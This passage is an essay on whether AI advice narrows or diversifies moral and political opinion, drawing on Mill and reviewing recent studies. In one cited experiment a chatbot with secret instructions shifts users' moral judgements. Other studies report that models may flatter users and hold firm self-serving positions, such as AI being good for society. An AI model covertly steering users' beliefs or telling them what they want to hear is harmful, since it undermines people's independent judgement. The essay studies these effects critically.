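A system may also nearly always give the same few answers even though it can give many. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times each to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The models gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. When asked repeatedly to write about a famous physicist, they named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Asking for alternatives brought out more variety, though much less than exists. The daughter can ask for an unusual view of her father's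 situation, but she first has to suspect that there is one.

### What people write and what they believe

People who write with AI may end up saying something different from what they would have said alone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. About half of the 55 used it heavily, and their essays were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. But participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

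A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had three models revise them. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in various directions. The models changed them more, and all in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. So a community's published opinions can grow more alike while its members' private opinions stay the same. This still matters for dissent, because people can learn only from the opinions they see.

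To learn whether consulting an AI system changes people's beliefs, researchers have to ask them what they think before and after. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did this in *DeliberationBench* with 4,088 Americans and six leading models. Each person rated some policy proposals from 0 to 10, talked to a model for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. The control group, a quarter of the participants, talked about travel instead of the proposals.

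About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Yet their opinions did not become more alike. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose by about 0.1. That rise was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group. In earlier experiments where Americans discussed the same proposals with each other, the standard deviation fell by about 0.13. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

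This is the best evidence against the fear that AI advice quickly narrows opinion, though it concerns one short conversation about politics. The spread of opinion can also stay the same while a minority disappears. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each moves up by one point. Their ratings stay equally far apart, but the number below the scale's midpoint falls from two to one. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models affected people's views. If that holds for moral advice, a community that uses six systems may get little more variety than one that uses a single system.

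*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice swayed people's judgements about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument. This looks more like deference than persuasion, although people may also take advice without an argument as a prompt to think of the reasons themselves.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their judgements. The chatbot made some judgements stricter and others more lenient, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants' judgements did not change on scenarios they discussed with an ordinary chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that a company could use a chatbot to influence its users'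 moral judgements, but not that a chatbot without that aim would do so.

Only one of these recent experiments found opinions moving closer together. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected on a policy with an AI system before discussing it in a group. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group shrank by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.37 in groups without this preparation. But people were responding to one another's arguments, and some of the extra agreement may have come from understanding those arguments better.

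### The lock-in hypothesis

AI might also narrow opinion too slowly for a short experiment to detect. People take opinions from an AI system, and developers then train its successors on what people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

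In their mathematical model, each person in a group tries to estimate some quantity by measuring it repeatedly, with random error. An AI adviser reports a combination of everyone's opinions, which each person then combines with her own measurements. She treats the report as independent evidence even though it already includes her opinion, so she counts that opinion twice and becomes too confident. The adviser then learns from her overconfident opinion.

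Suppose there are *N* − 1 people. Let λ₁ be the weight that the adviser gives to each person's opinion and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the adviser's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Each time an opinion travels from the people to the adviser and back, its influence is multiplied by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is less than 1, the influence of old opinions fades and everyone approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, that influence grows until new measurements hardly count. With 100 people, the number exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. If both are 0.11, the number is 1.21, and after ten trips an old opinion has almost seven times its original influence.

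In the theorem, a "false" belief is any belief that is not exactly right, so the result is less serious than it sounds. In the example with weights of 0.11, the model's equations imply that the group's final error is typically only about 3% of a single measurement's usual error, because the early errors of 100 people mostly cancel out. The loop is much more dangerous if the early evidence misleads everyone in the same direction, because the loop then preserves the mistake after better evidence arrives.

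Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both the 100 people and the adviser. The simulated people began with opinions taken from an online debating forum. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. But the simulation gave them no new evidence about the topics, and a language model playing a person may defer more readily than a person would.

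Their evidence from real users is mixed. They examined about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT, focusing on ideas about morality, politics or religion. Over a year, the range of these ideas narrowed among users of GPT-4 and widened among users of GPT-3.5. Each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend turned downwards.

Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users. All six of their measures pointed to less variety after the updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for their main measure was not. They call the evidence preliminary, since something else may have changed at the same time. People's messages to a chatbot also reveal only part of what they believe. For example, a man who stops asking about abortion and starts asking for help with job applications may not have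 changed his mind about the issue.

### Help for a lone dissenter

AI advice can also create dissent. Suppose the daughter has a sister who feels it would be wrong to force their father to move but can't say why. A doctor agrees with the rest of the family. In ten minutes, an AI system can explain to the sister why a competent adult may take risks with his own life, suggest ways to make his house safer, and help her prepare for her brother's objections. In Mill's day she would have needed a good education or a well-educated friend.

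She can also test her opinion before anyone knows she holds it. Mill described a fear of shocking conclusions, and a private conversation removes some of that fear. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, cite research suggesting that people worry less about being judged by a chatbot than by another person.

Chatbots that argue back seem to make people reconsider. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people in which 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one.

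Suppose that 90 people in 100 hold the common opinion, that all 100 talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them, and that 59% of them switch sides. The common opinion then has about 43 supporters. This would happen whether the common opinion was true or false, so this kind of opposition can produce much dissent without bringing a community closer to the truth.

A chatbot may also make it easier for people to disagree with their own side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested conversations in which a chatbot played a Democrat or a Republican. Polarisation fell when the chatbot unexpectedly disagreed with someone from its own party or agreed with someone from the other. People who learn that their party contains different opinions may be less inclined to treat its dissenters as traitors.

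But others can learn from a dissenter's opinion only if she voices it. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that people may come to prefer arguing with a machine because it is easier. If the sister explains her view to a chatbot, feels better and says nothing to her brother, the family gains nothing from her dissent.

### Opposition from a machine

Mill preferred sincere opponents to invented ones. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared small groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking. People may reasonably take an objection less seriously if they know its author is only playing a part.

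Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have designed a machine opponent with Mill in mind. Their prototype, CONSIDER, first asks a user to choose a topic such as abortion and to say what she believes, why, and how strongly. It then summarises her view for her to correct. A separate AI agent writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including the values and claims that person would not give up. Another agent argues from that profile, which should keep it from drifting towards the user's view. Finally, the program points out where the two sides agreed and disagreed, and whether they differed about facts or values.

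The aim is for the user to understand the disagreement better, whether or not she changes her mind. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but nobody has yet tested whether it improves users' understanding. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that it may draw its opponents from too narrow a range of moral views, that users may simply try to win, and that an attack on a belief close to someone's identity may make her hold it more firmly.

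A program like this seems best at providing the opposition that Mill argued people need to understand their own beliefs. It could also show them part of a truth they had missed, if somebody has written about it or the program can work it out. It is least able to replace a dissenter who knows something that nobody has told it. The father may refuse to move because his wife died in the house, and a chatbot arguing his side will not mention this unless someone in the family knows and has told it.

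An experiment with groups of AI agents shows another way artificial dissent can fail. Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, had groups of five agents discuss a false claim as though it were settled, such as the claim that Napoleon was abnormally short. After four turns, the program gave them the correct information. In some groups, it also told each agent to find a different flaw in the group's view whenever the agents' answers became too similar.

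With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, this instruction made the groups 17.7 percentage points more likely to give up the false claim. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents' answers also became more varied, but the groups gave up the claim only about 26% or 27% of the time, with or without the instruction. In a sample of the Gemini agents' replies, 94% kept the false claim and only found new explanations for it, compared with 24% for GPT-4o-mini.

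The experiment used small models answering factual questions, and newer ones may behave differently. But it gives a reason not to judge an AI debate by how different the speeches sound, since five agents can disagree about why something is true without any of them considering that it might be false.

### Whether argument can correct the adviser

Mill thought that we may rely on an opinion only if it has stood open to refutation. To apply this to AI advisers, we need to know whether good arguments change their answers. In *MILLSTONE*, a benchmark named after Mill, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested nine models on 107 disputed issues in American life, from abortion to whether golf is a sport. They asked each question in neutral terms, first without arguments and then with arguments by human writers, which were evenly balanced, split three to one, or all on one side.

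When given no arguments, the models often took firm positions. In 222 of 575 combinations of a model and an issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time. Every model tested on the full set always agreed that AI is good for society. Arguments changed the models' positions on many issues, but on some issues even one-sided arguments had no effect. Four models sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the arguments. One of them, a small Llama model, favoured a TikTok ban more after reading only arguments against it.

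Triedman and Shmatikov point out that their score also measures how easily someone could manipulate a model by controlling what it reads. An adviser that accepts whatever it read last will give up true opinions as readily as false ones, which is not what Mill had in mind. The benchmark cannot measure whether a model gives up errors more readily than truths, because Triedman and Shmatikov do not assume that either side is right.

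An AI adviser can also be very open to argument in each conversation while its advice to everyone else stays the same. If a critic persuades a doctor that her usual advice is wrong, the doctor can give her next patient better advice. But if the sister persuades an AI system that her father should stay at home, it will normally give the next family the same advice as before. Her argument reaches other users only if the developer changes the system, or if she publishes it where the system or its successors will find it.

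Developers therefore have much control over how their systems influence opinion, and some have published rules about it. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI said that its assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by leaving out certain viewpoints. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic said it wanted them to offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting their own views. One reason it gave was that a system talking to so many people could affect society far more by promoting its views than one person could.

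A company that followed these sensible rules would avoid the secret persuasion in the experiment with 53 people. But the daughter's adviser may have followed them too, since it covered both sides, hid nothing and left the decision to her. If it slightly favours the care home in every such conversation, most families may still end up agreeing with it, and nobody will be able to find anything wrong in any single conversation.
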